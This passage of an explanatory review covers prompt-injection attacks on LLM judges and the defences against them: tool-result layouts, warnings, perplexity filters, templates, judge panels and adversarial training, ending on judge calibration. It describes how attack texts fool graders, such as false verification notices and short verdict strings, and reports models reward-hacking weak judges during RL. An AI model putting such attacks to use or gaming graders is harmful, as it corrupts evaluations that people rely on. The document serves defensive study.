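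Li and colleagues also used StruQ only as a prompt format. They separated the sections and removed reserved markers from the candidate, but they didn't train a model to respect the separation. Their result therefore shows the effect of strict delimiters, but not how well a trained StruQ model would judge translations.

Part of the contrast with the earlier spotlighting results probably comes from how each team counted successes. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the command and returned the keyword. RobustJudge counts any rise in the quality-corrected score, so an attack would still count as successful if a defence cut the rise from nine points to one. The comparison of defences gives only success rates, without the average score shifts that would show whether this happened.

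### Message roles and the mock tool call

Another approach relies on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks tool results below system and user messages. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives tool messages "no authority". Meta also expects its recent models to follow the hierarchy. Many other companies support OpenAI's message format but haven't published rules of their own.

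For this reason, Gros and Gleave put the candidate in a tool result in a May 2026 test, expecting this to help. In their setup, the software writes a message in which the model appears to call a tool that fetches the candidate. A second message presents the candidate as the tool's result. They call this a mock tool call because the model never made the call.

A small experiment in *SecAlign* had given some reason for optimism. It put untrusted data in the output of a dummy tool, and attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 1% of the time. However, it used one simple attack with no search for a better one, and the model wasn't acting as a judge.

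Gros and Gleave compared five layouts.

| Layout | System message | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | None | Instructions, question and candidate | None |
| Separate roles | Instructions | Question and candidate | None |
| Tool result | Instructions | Question | Candidate |
| Separate roles with warning | Instructions and warning | Question and candidate | None |
| Tool result with warning | Instructions and warning | Question | Candidate |

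The warning tells the judge that the candidate may contain hostile text, and instructs it not to follow any instructions there and to treat the candidate strictly as text to evaluate. In the last layout, the tool description also includes a warning.

They ran these layouts on seven models and the three tasks described earlier: mathematics grading (GSM8K), scoring (MT-Bench) and pairwise comparison (Arena-Hard). They compared the tool-result layout with each of the two ordinary layouts, and compared the two layouts that had warnings with each other. After they excluded one model's unreadable MT-Bench replies, 60 comparisons remained.

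Moving the candidate into a tool result clearly raised the attack success rate in 29 of the 60 comparisons and clearly lowered it in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. A result this one-sided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Results on mathematics grading

The effect was strongest on mathematics, where the tool result was clearly worse in 17 of 21 comparisons. The table shows the average attack success rate for each judge.

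| Judge | Single message | Separate roles | Tool result | Separate roles with warning | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
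| Qwen3-8b | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Moving the instructions into the system message, which should have given them more authority, did not help most judges either. Attacks succeeded slightly or moderately more often against six of the seven judges with separate roles than with a single message, though Gros and Gleave did not calculate intervals for that comparison.

Layout made a large difference for GPT-5.4. With a warning in the system message and the candidate in the user message, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on average, and the upper quartile across searches was 0%. With the same warning but the candidate in a tool result, the average was 63% and the upper quartile was 86%. The attackers searched directly against the prompt that produced the 2% figure, so it is stronger evidence of robustness than a test with fixed templates would give, though a longer search might still find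 a successful attack.

Only Gemma-4-26b clearly did better with the tool result. When both layouts included a warning, attacks succeeded 15% of the time with the tool result and 34% without it. Sonnet 4.6 also did slightly better with the tool result under that condition, but the interval runs from a 28-point reduction in attack success to a 10-point increase. Without a warning, the tool result was the worst layout for both models.

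### The other two tasks

On MT-Bench, using a tool result was clearly worse in 5 of the 18 comparisons, all of them for Gemma or Qwen3-8b. The two GPT models had slightly lower success rates with a tool result, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The layouts looked more similar than they were because the parser could record a score that the judge had only quoted. When Gros and Gleave repeated the searches with a parser that reads the last score, putting the text in a tool result was clearly worse in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Attacks on Sonnet succeeded 1% of the time with a single message and 21% with a tool result. For Qwen3.5-flash, the rates were 1% and 28%.

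Arena-Hard was the hardest task to attack. Without a tool result, success rates were 10% or lower for every judge except Qwen3-8b. The tool result was clearly worse in 7 of 21 comparisons. Three of those seven involved Qwen3-8b, which also became less reliable at choosing between honest answers with the tool result.

### What the warnings changed

Gros and Gleave also tested each layout with and without its warning, in 42 comparisons. The warning made attacks clearly less successful in seven comparisons and clearly more successful in three. On mathematics, with the candidate in the user message, it lowered the attack success rate by 41 points for GPT-5.4 and 30 points for Sonnet. With the candidate in a tool result, it lowered the rate for Sonnet by 64 points. It had no clear effect on Haiku or Qwen3-8b in either layout.

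All three increases occurred on MT-Bench with a tool result, and they may also be due to the parser. With the last-score parser, the same three judges had lower success rates with the warning than without it.

A warning is worth trying because it takes only a few sentences and sometimes helps a great deal, but a result for one model is a poor guide to another. With the same warning in the system message, success rates were 2% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.4-mini, even though both models come from the same company and generation.

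### More reasoning and the tool result

Most of the judges in these tests ran without extended reasoning. The replay of mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini at medium reasoning covered all five layouts.

| Layout | Default setting | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 71% | 25% |
| Separate roles | 75% | 25% |
| Tool result | 97% | 27% |
| Separate roles with warning | 65% | 11% |
| Tool result with warning | 94% | 8% |

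The tool result's disadvantage almost disappeared, and the warnings now seemed to help in both layouts. The replay supports combining more reasoning with a warning, but without a new search it can't show that the layout stops mattering once attackers adapt.

### Do judges trust tool results too much?

Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to believe tool results during training. A web search or a Python program usually returns true information, so a model may come to treat a tool as a source of facts even if it should not take orders from it. The attack texts they inspected fit this idea. These typically repeated the verdict the attacker wanted, then either stated that an earlier check had confirmed the answer or claimed the authority to decide the mark. A notice that a check has passed looks normal in a program's output.

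This explanation requires the model to recognize that the text came from a tool. Ye and colleagues found that models often fail to do so. They made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text, each wrapped in the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, answer or tool. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tags from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

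Ye and colleagues next applied the probe to text whose style and tags disagreed, and found that the style overrode the tags. They used a short conversation about gardening in which gpt-oss-20b had written some passages of reasoning. The probe gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct tags, and 83% with no tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the passages came from a user was only 2%.

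In all four models, the probe also gave text written like a user's request a 76 to 88% probability of being user text when it was inside tool tags, and less than a 20% probability of being a tool result. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

The probe's measure of confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This correlation can't show that confusion causes the failures, but another experiment is evidence that it does. When Ye and colleagues reworded forged reasoning, a different kind of attack, to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

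Role confusion explains only part of the judges' results. If models largely ignore tool tags, moving the candidate into a tool result should make little difference. This could explain why the move didn't help, but not why it did harm in 29 comparisons.

The two accounts are compatible if the attack text resembles tool output. Its style would then match its tags, and the model might trust it as much as it usually trusts tool output. Neither study tested this, but researchers could run the probes on successful attack texts in judges with public weights, such as Qwen3-8b. They could also compare a false notice of verification with a plain command in each layout. If excessive trust in tools is the cause, placing the text in a tool result should increase the notice's success rate more than the command's.

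The tool layout changes the position of the candidate's text and its delimiters as well as its role, and these other changes could also explain the results. In the ordinary mathematics prompt, a short instruction to evaluate the candidate follows the candidate's text. In the tool layout, the prompt ends with the attacker's text. The ordinary prompts for the other two tasks also mark the end of the candidate, but the tool versions do not. Adding the same closing instruction after the tool result would separate these effects. Gros and Gleave acknowledge that other wordings, or a more realistic sequence of tool calls, might produce different trends.

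### Better discrimination or more caution

A judge might resist more attacks because it has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which would raise d', or because it has become stricter with all answers, which would raise c.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same measures to chatbots that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families and tested 13 models. One family instructed the model to treat outside text as untrusted, and another instructed it to process supplied text as data without following instructions inside it. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague statement of priorities to explicit rules with a default action for uncertain cases.

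The table reverses the paper's sign for c so that a higher c means the models refused more readily, just as a higher c means a stricter judge.

| System prompt | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | −0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | −0.44 |
| Explicit with a default action | 2.41 | −0.36 |

The models became more likely to refuse as the prompts became clearer, but d' barely changed. A model with the values in the first row would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the values in the last row, it would refuse about 80% and 5.8%. The choice of prompt family also affected c much more than d'. All 13 models were stricter with prompts that put refusal first than with prompts that put answering first.

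Refusing a request is a different task from grading an answer, and these requests did not contain text that attacked a grader. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels in 69% of 105 cases. Their results are a reason to check whether an isolation prompt merely makes a judge stricter, but they don't show whether it does.

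In Gros and Gleave's mathematics tests, the warning lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2%. The model still graded every ordinary answer in the controls correctly, whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that greater strictness doesn't explain the improvement, since a stricter judge would have failed some of the right answers.

However, these controls were so easy that all seven judges graded at least 99.5% of them correctly in every layout, so a modest change in strictness would not show up. The controls also contained no correct answers with suspicious text attached. If a student gives the right year in a history answer but adds a command to the grader, a judge that fails the answer has detected the manipulation but marked a correct answer wrong. To measure d' under attack, testers would have to attach the same hostile text to right and wrong answers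 and compare how often the judge rejects each.

### Claims that give no orders

A judge can treat the whole candidate answer as data and still believe a false claim in it. For example, if the student writes that a historian has confirmed 1987, the sentence contains no instruction for the grader to ignore.

Marking and encoding don't solve this problem because the judge still has to understand the text to assess it. Once the model reads past the markers or decodes the cipher, the claim is as persuasive as before. SecAlign-style training doesn't solve it either, because it teaches a model to follow one instruction over another, and a statement about the Berlin Wall contains no competing instruction to reject.

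Many warnings are also worded in a way that doesn't cover attacks without instructions. Gros and Gleave warn the judge not to follow instructions in the candidate, but a notice that some earlier check has passed is a statement of fact. Attack texts of this kind were common in the mathematics test, which may be one reason the warning failed to protect several judges.

Knowing the source can still help a judge assess some claims. A student's assurance that an expert approves of his answer is very weak evidence, because he gains if the grader believes it. An operator could therefore add a rule that nothing in the candidate answer counts as evidence of its own correctness. Such a rule goes beyond isolation because it specifies how much weight the judge should give a statement, as well as where the statement came from. The evidence for such rules is mixed. In the small test by Hwang and colleagues,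 a warning to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals and had no effect on others.

A plausible explanation is even harder to exclude, because honest students also support their answers with dates and events. A grader that ignored all such material could not mark an essay. To reject the argument for 1987, the model has to find the false step, and knowing that a student wrote the paragraph doesn't help it do that.

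## Filters, prompt templates and panels of judges

An operator who doesn't trust the judge to ignore hostile text can try to keep that text from reaching the judge. The history teacher could screen each answer and grade the suspicious ones by hand, or have the software alter every answer to disrupt any attack.

### How filters and re-tokenisation work

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds unlikely. For a text of N tokens:

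perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks any candidate whose perplexity is above a set threshold. This works well against the garbled strings that token-swapping searches such as GCG produce, but a command to the grader in ordinary English may score no higher than an honest answer. Averaging over a long text can also hide a short garbled passage, so a windowed filter scores each stretch separately. Li and colleagues used windows of five sentences.

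An LLM detector is an extra model call that checks whether the candidate looks like an attack before the judge receives it. It can recognise a command in plain English, but an attacker may be able to fool the detector as well as the judge.

Re-tokenisation lets every input through but cuts its words into smaller tokens than usual, so "instructions" might reach the judge as "instr", "uct" and "ions". The judge can still read the text, but an attack that depends on particular tokens may stop working.

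RobustJudge includes all four defences, again on machine translation.

| Defence | ASR left | Benign utility kept | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.73% | 100% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 27.71% | 43.33% | Two scoring passes |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.68% | 40.00% | One pass per window, plus one |
| LLM detector | 27.33% | 66.67% | One LLM call |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.79% | 29.67% | No extra model call |

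Re-tokenisation allowed the fewest successful attacks, but it also disrupted ordinary scoring the most. A judge of translations has to assess exact wording, which may be hard when the words are split into pieces.

The perplexity filter did slightly worse than random blocking would have. It blocked 56.67% of honest candidates, and blocking the same share of all candidates at random would have cut the attack success rate to 25.9%, compared with 27.71% for the filter. The windowed filter did a little better than random blocking (21.68% against 23.9%). Only the LLM detector did clearly better (27.33% against 39.8%).

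The filters' acceptance rates for honest candidates equal exactly 13, 12 and 20 out of 30, so the test may have used as few as 30 honest candidates. With a sample that small, the detector's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 80%.

### The combined risk score

The LLM detector does best of the eight defences on Li and colleagues' combined score, the average of remaining attack success and lost utility:

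(27.33 + 33.33) / 2 = 30.33

The equal weights amount to assuming that half of all candidates are attacks and that both kinds of error cost the same. A more general version is:

risk = a × ASR + (1 − a) × w × (utility lost)

Here a is the share of candidates that are attacks, and w is the harm of losing an honest verdict relative to the harm of a successful attack. The table compares the original score with the score for an operator who faces one attack in every 20 candidates (a = 0.05), with w still at 1.

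| Defence | Half are attacks | One in 20 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| LLM detector | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| Delimiters | 33.9 | 9.3 |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 40.8 | 58.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 42.2 | 55.2 |
| Re-tokenisation | 43.6 | 67.7 |

When attacks are rare, the detector falls from first to fifth among the eight defences, behind the four that only change the prompt. If blocking an honest answer counts as twice as bad as passing a dishonest one, the detector's score rises to about 65 (lower is better), while having no defence still scores 3. For the detector to be worth using at this attack rate, a successful attack would have to be about 20 times as bad as a blocked honest answer. That may be true of a medical licensing exam, but probably not of a history quiz.

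The score also counts a blocked answer and a distorted mark as the same kind of loss. A teacher can mark a blocked answer by hand, whereas a distorted mark may go unnoticed. But marking by hand takes time. If 50 of 1,000 answers were attacks, the detector would flag about 317 honest answers and perhaps 27 attacks, so the teacher would have to mark about a third of the answers.

### Pattern filters and trained classifiers

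Maloyan and Namiot tested three other filters in 2025. The first used GPT-2 to flag text with unusually high, low or uneven perplexity. The second searched for typical injection phrases, and the third was a small classifier trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts. The table shows how often attacks got past them.

| Filter | Plain command | Text from an adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 45.3% | 58.4% |
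| Phrase patterns | 32.1% | 63.7% |
| Trained classifier | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| All three | 18.5% | 42.1% |

The three filters miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict. If their errors were independent, only about 6% of the plain commands and 25% of the search texts would get past all three. It is also unclear why a third of the plain commands evaded the phrase filter, since the command printed in the paper matches one of the printed patterns except for a capital letter. Maloyan and Namiot don't report how many honest candidates the filters blocked, so these figures can't show whether the filters are worth using.

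The October 2026 thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reuses these data and relabels the evasion rates as attack success rates. But an attack succeeds only if the text gets past the filters and then fools the judge. If the search text fooled judges as often after passing all three filters as it did without them (53.2% of the time), the overall success rate would be about 22%, not the 42.1% evasion rate.

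Classifiers detect an attack better when they have been trained on the same kind of attack. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to detect passages with unrelated sentences inserted. The one trained on random sentences missed under 1% of passages containing them in the two main test sets and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary passages. The other, trained on hateful sentences, missed about 25% of the passages with random sentences. It also wrongly flagged 12.6% of ordinary passages from a collection of financial questions and answers, perhaps because people write coarsely on internet forums.

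### The choice of template

The wording and structure of the judge prompt can matter more than any added defence. Li and colleagues ran the fake-completion attack on four small judges with three widely used pairwise templates and one of their own. The table gives the pairwise attack success rates on translation.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.92% | 3.33% | 7.08% | 14.17% |
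| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.00% | 39.17% | 27.50% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.50% | 96.25% | 49.17% | 14.17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.67% | 0.00% | 73.33% | 1.67% |

No standard template is safest for every judge. The Arena-Hard template gave the worst result for Mistral-7B and the best for Llama-3.1-8B, so an operator who changes the judge model has to retest the template.

To build the optimised template, Li and colleagues divided judge prompts into six components: the role, the instruction to score or compare, a request for the judge's own answer, the criteria, a request for an explanation, and the output format. Starting with Arena-Hard, they tried different versions of one component at a time, holding the other five fixed, and kept the version with the lowest attack success rate before moving to the next. They went through all six components three times. This method, called coordinate ascent, needs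 far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it can miss two changes that help only when made together.

The search used one judge (OpenChat-3.5), one attack (fake completion) and one language pair (Chinese to English). The resulting template has the judge write its own translation, compare both candidates with it, correct any errors and explain its preference before giving a verdict. It includes no warning about attacks. Arena-Hard already asks for the judge's own answer, so that step can't be why Mistral-7B's rate fell from 96.25% to 14.17%.

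Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the optimised template consistently outperforms the existing ones. It brought large gains for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but on OpenChat-3.5, the judge used in the search, the attack succeeded more than four times as often with it as with the Arena-Hard template. The search may have found wording that helps on Chinese to English and hurts elsewhere. The gain was smaller against the combined attack, which succeeded against Mistral-7B 38.33% of the time with the optimised template and 42.50% with the vanilla one. The paper doesn't report how the optimised template affects comparisons between honest answers.

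### A defensive prompt for relevance judges

Tamber and Lin checked a defensive prompt against human labels. They added two rules to the prompt of their GPT-4o judge (August 2024 version): give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content, and never give a 3, the top score, to a passage that includes completely unrelated material. The table shows the results on one of their two main test sets, and results on the other were similar.

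| | Default prompt | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence inserted, score of 3 | 42.5% | 9.8% |
| Random sentence inserted, score of 2 or 3 | 96.6% | 89.5% |
| Hateful sentence inserted, score of 3 | 24.0% | 0.9% |
| Hateful sentence inserted, score of 2 or 3 | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| Average difference from human scores | 0.563 | 0.637 |

The rules worked roughly as worded. The rule about unrelated material forbids only a score of 3, so most passages with a random sentence still got a 2.

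In the last row, the gap between the judge's scores and people's relevance labels grew by 13%. On the second test set it grew by 22%, from 0.461 to 0.564. Tamber and Lin leave the cause open. Ordinary web passages often contain stray sentences, which the new rules penalise but the people who labelled the passages may have overlooked. Using this prompt in a search engine would make scores for ordinary pages less accurate overall, in exchange for protection against the few pages that somebody has tampered with.

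### Why a panel might help

Instead of improving one judge, an operator can ask several and take the majority verdict. According to the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, a majority becomes more accurate as voters join, provided that each is right more than half the time and they err independently. If an attack fools each of three judges with probability p, independently, it fools the majority with probability:

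3p² − 2p³

An attack that works on each judge 30% of the time would fool the panel 21.6% of the time. One that works on each judge 70% of the time would fool the panel 78.4% of the time, so a panel of weak judges is worse than a single weak judge.

Maloyan and Namiot tested panels that took the majority verdict or the median score and required at least 60% agreement.

| Panel | Plain command | Text from an adaptive search |
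|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed architectures | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| 5 judges, mixed architectures | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed architectures | 12.4% | 19.3% |

The thesis reports that the larger panels lower the success rate of the search text by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with the most vulnerable single judge, Gemma-3-4B, for which the rate was 73.8%. The rate for Claude 3 Opus alone was 42.9%, so an operator already using it would lower the rate by 3.5 points with the mixed panel of three and by 23.6 points with the panel of seven, which needs about seven times the computation.

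These results are also better than independent voting would produce. If the five judges named in the paper erred independently at their individual rates, the search text would fool a majority of them about 66% of the time, but the reported rate is 26.8%. The thesis acknowledges that the jury theorem doesn't explain the gain. It suggests that models with different architectures make different mistakes, and that text tuned on one model works less well on others. Different mistakes alone can't explain the gain, because the 66% figure already assumes independent errors. Even at the paper's lower success rates for transferred attacks, the text would still fool a majority about half the time. The paper doesn't list the members of each panel, and the panel of seven is larger than its list of judges, so some members may have been stronger models. The size of the benefit is uncertain until somebody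 repeats the test with named members.

### When judges share weaknesses

Two 2026 studies without attacks found that judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is:

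effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Giving more accurate judges more weight made little difference. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

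*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies, so using judges from several companies does not guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples and using the same set to choose the voting method.

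An attack can beat a panel by exploiting weaknesses that its judges share. If a string works only because of one model's quirk, the other judges will probably outvote that model. Plausible explanations are more dangerous to a panel, because they made most of the JUPE judges accept more wrong answers. An attacker who can query the panel can also search for text that fools a majority of the judges.

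Letting judges confer gives attackers another way to mislead them. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) studied panels whose judges assess images and can read one another's opinions. An outside model wrote a confident but false statement about the image, and the researchers presented it to the judges as another member's independent judgement. The judges readily accepted it, and these invented statements did more damage than real mistakes by other judges. The proposed remedy is to collect every member's vote before any discussion and check quoted opinions against those votes.

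### Training judges on attacks

An operator with access to a judge's weights can train it on attacks that have fooled it or similar models. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) extended the work on nearly empty answers with an automated search. The search uses a judge model to generate likely solution openings of up to seven tokens, and keeps those that change a "no" to a "yes" when they replace the whole answer.

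For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that worked. This overstates the danger from any single string, since some sets contained hundreds of strings and the median string worked about 30% of the time. The strings were less effective when added to a complete wrong solution, succeeding 58.1% of the time against Omni-Judge, 27.5% against Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma judges.

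One of the judges that Zhao and colleagues had trained to reject bare openings resisted the new strings fairly well. On 2 to 10% of the questions, at least one string fooled it when used in place of the answer. No string fooled it when added to a wrong solution. The searches had targeted other models, so a search against this judge might find more strings that fool it.

Li, Wu and Liu then trained Omni-Judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half mixed the strings they had found with realistic wrong answers. They measured how often at least one string in a test set fooled the judge.

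| Training examples | Strings like those in training | Strings from other model families |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Unsorted sample of strings | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Balanced sample of nine types of string | Not given here | 10.0% |

Training on an unsorted sample made the judge immune to familiar strings but no safer against unfamiliar ones, so a test that reused the training strings would have been badly misleading. With the balanced sample, which covered more kinds of trick, unfamiliar strings fooled the judge two thirds less often. The success rate for 3,954 strings from a fresh search was 12.3%.

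Filtering was even more effective for Omni-Judge, where removing every string with special symbols, role markers or words that suggest a verdict lowered the rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also worked on that judge. Submitting one common word of agreement as the whole answer changed its verdict on 50 to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset. A filter that blocked that word would also block many legitimate answers.

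Li, Wu and Liu also used Qwen3-30B to reward another model during reinforcement learning. With the original judge, the model learned to earn rewards for wrong answers in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. With the retrained judge, this happened in none of the 20 runs. It still happened in some other set-ups, including one that trained a smaller model. All these experiments concern short strings with no real argument, so they don't show whether similar training would help a judge reject a well-argued case for 1987.

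## Measuring and correcting a judge's confidence

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through, and judges also make mistakes on honest answers. If a judge could estimate how likely each verdict was to be right, the history teacher could accept the verdicts with the highest estimates and mark the other answers by hand. The estimates first need to be accurate on honest answers, but they often aren't.

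### Four sources of confidence

Confidence in a verdict is an estimate of the probability that the verdict is correct. An operator can get one in four ways.

| Source | What the software uses | Cost per verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to the verdict it wrote | One call | Some models don't provide them, and written reasoning distorts them |
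| Stated percentage | A number the judge writes next to its verdict | One call | Judges favour round numbers and sometimes break the format |
| Repeated samples | The share of runs that gave the same verdict | One call per run | A judge may repeat the same mistake every time |
| Several judges | The share of judges that gave the same verdict | One call per judge | Judges often make the same mistakes |

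To get a confidence from token probabilities, the software reads the raw scores, called logits, that the model gave to each possible verdict. For a judge that answers "yes" or "no":

P(no) = e^(logit of "no") / (e^(logit of "no") + e^(logit of "yes"))

With logits of 3 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the confidence in "no" is 88%. This takes no extra computation, but it requires usable token probabilities, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3. They also found that these probabilities mean little when a model reasons in writing first. Once the model has written that the answer is C, it will almost certainly write C again in the answer field, even if its reasoning was doubtful. The history teacher's grader has this problem because it gives a reason before it fills in the field.

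A stated percentage works with any model, but it is a coarse measure. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the percentages from standard chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. Small judges may also fail to give a number. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, could not read a score in 21% of the replies from one small Gemma model. Across eight small judges, the failure rate ranged from 2% to 11% depending on the wording of the request.

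Repeated sampling measures how consistent a judge is, not how often it is right. A judge that always wrongly accepts 1987 as the year the Berlin Wall fell would get a confidence of 100%. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The nine judges in Kohli's study provided about as much information as two independent ones, so a unanimous vote from them is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

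### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration depends on the candidates as well as the judge, so a judge that is calibrated on history quizzes may not be calibrated on essays.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts verdicts into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

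ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70%.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. Papers often multiply this by 100 and report it as 14.

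Testers subtract a judge's accuracy from its average confidence to find out whether it is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show. This judge is 85% confident on average and right 71% of the time, so it is overconfident by 14 percentage points. ECE also depends on how the tester forms the groups, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group.

The Brier score avoids grouping. For each verdict, p is the confidence and o is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

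Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A correct verdict at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The judge in the example scores 0.229. If it had stated 50% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.25, regardless of how many verdicts were correct.

### Calibrated but useless

A judge can have a perfect ECE without helping the teacher decide which verdicts to check. The table compares the judge from the example with two other hypothetical judges that are also right on 71 of 100 verdicts. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

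| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 0.14 | 0.229 | 0.56 |
| States 71% every time | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| States 99% when right and 90% when wrong | 0.27 | 0.235 | 1.00 |

The judge that always states 71% is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score, but its confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts are right. The last judge has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet a teacher who accepted only its verdicts above 95% would catch every mistake. A tester therefore needs to report AUROC or a similar measure alongside calibration. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, unlike d', introduced earlier, which measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones.

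### Measured overconfidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) measured the confidence of 14 judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The team asked each judge to state its confidence as a percentage, then ran it ten times and took the share of runs that agreed. They also used token probabilities for some of the models and reported the resulting ECE for eight. The table shows some of the results, with ECE multiplied by 100.

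| Judge | Accuracy (stated-percentage test) | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
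| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-4o's ECE was between 39 and 47, depending on the method. Judging by its figures, up to 97% of its ten runs agreed on average, but the majority verdict was right only half the time. The extra runs often brought no benefit, as nine of the 14 judges had a higher ECE with ten runs than when they stated their confidence as a percentage.

Some of these figures may overstate the problem. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, yet Mistral-Nemo was right in only 20% of cases and GPT-4.1-nano in 27%. Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If their scoring also counted unreadable replies as wrong, or verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, the accuracy figures would reflect more than the choice the judge was confident about. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's results on one measure are also switched between two of the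 paper's tables. If their whole rows were switched, GPT-4o's ECE for stated percentages would be 36, which is still very high.

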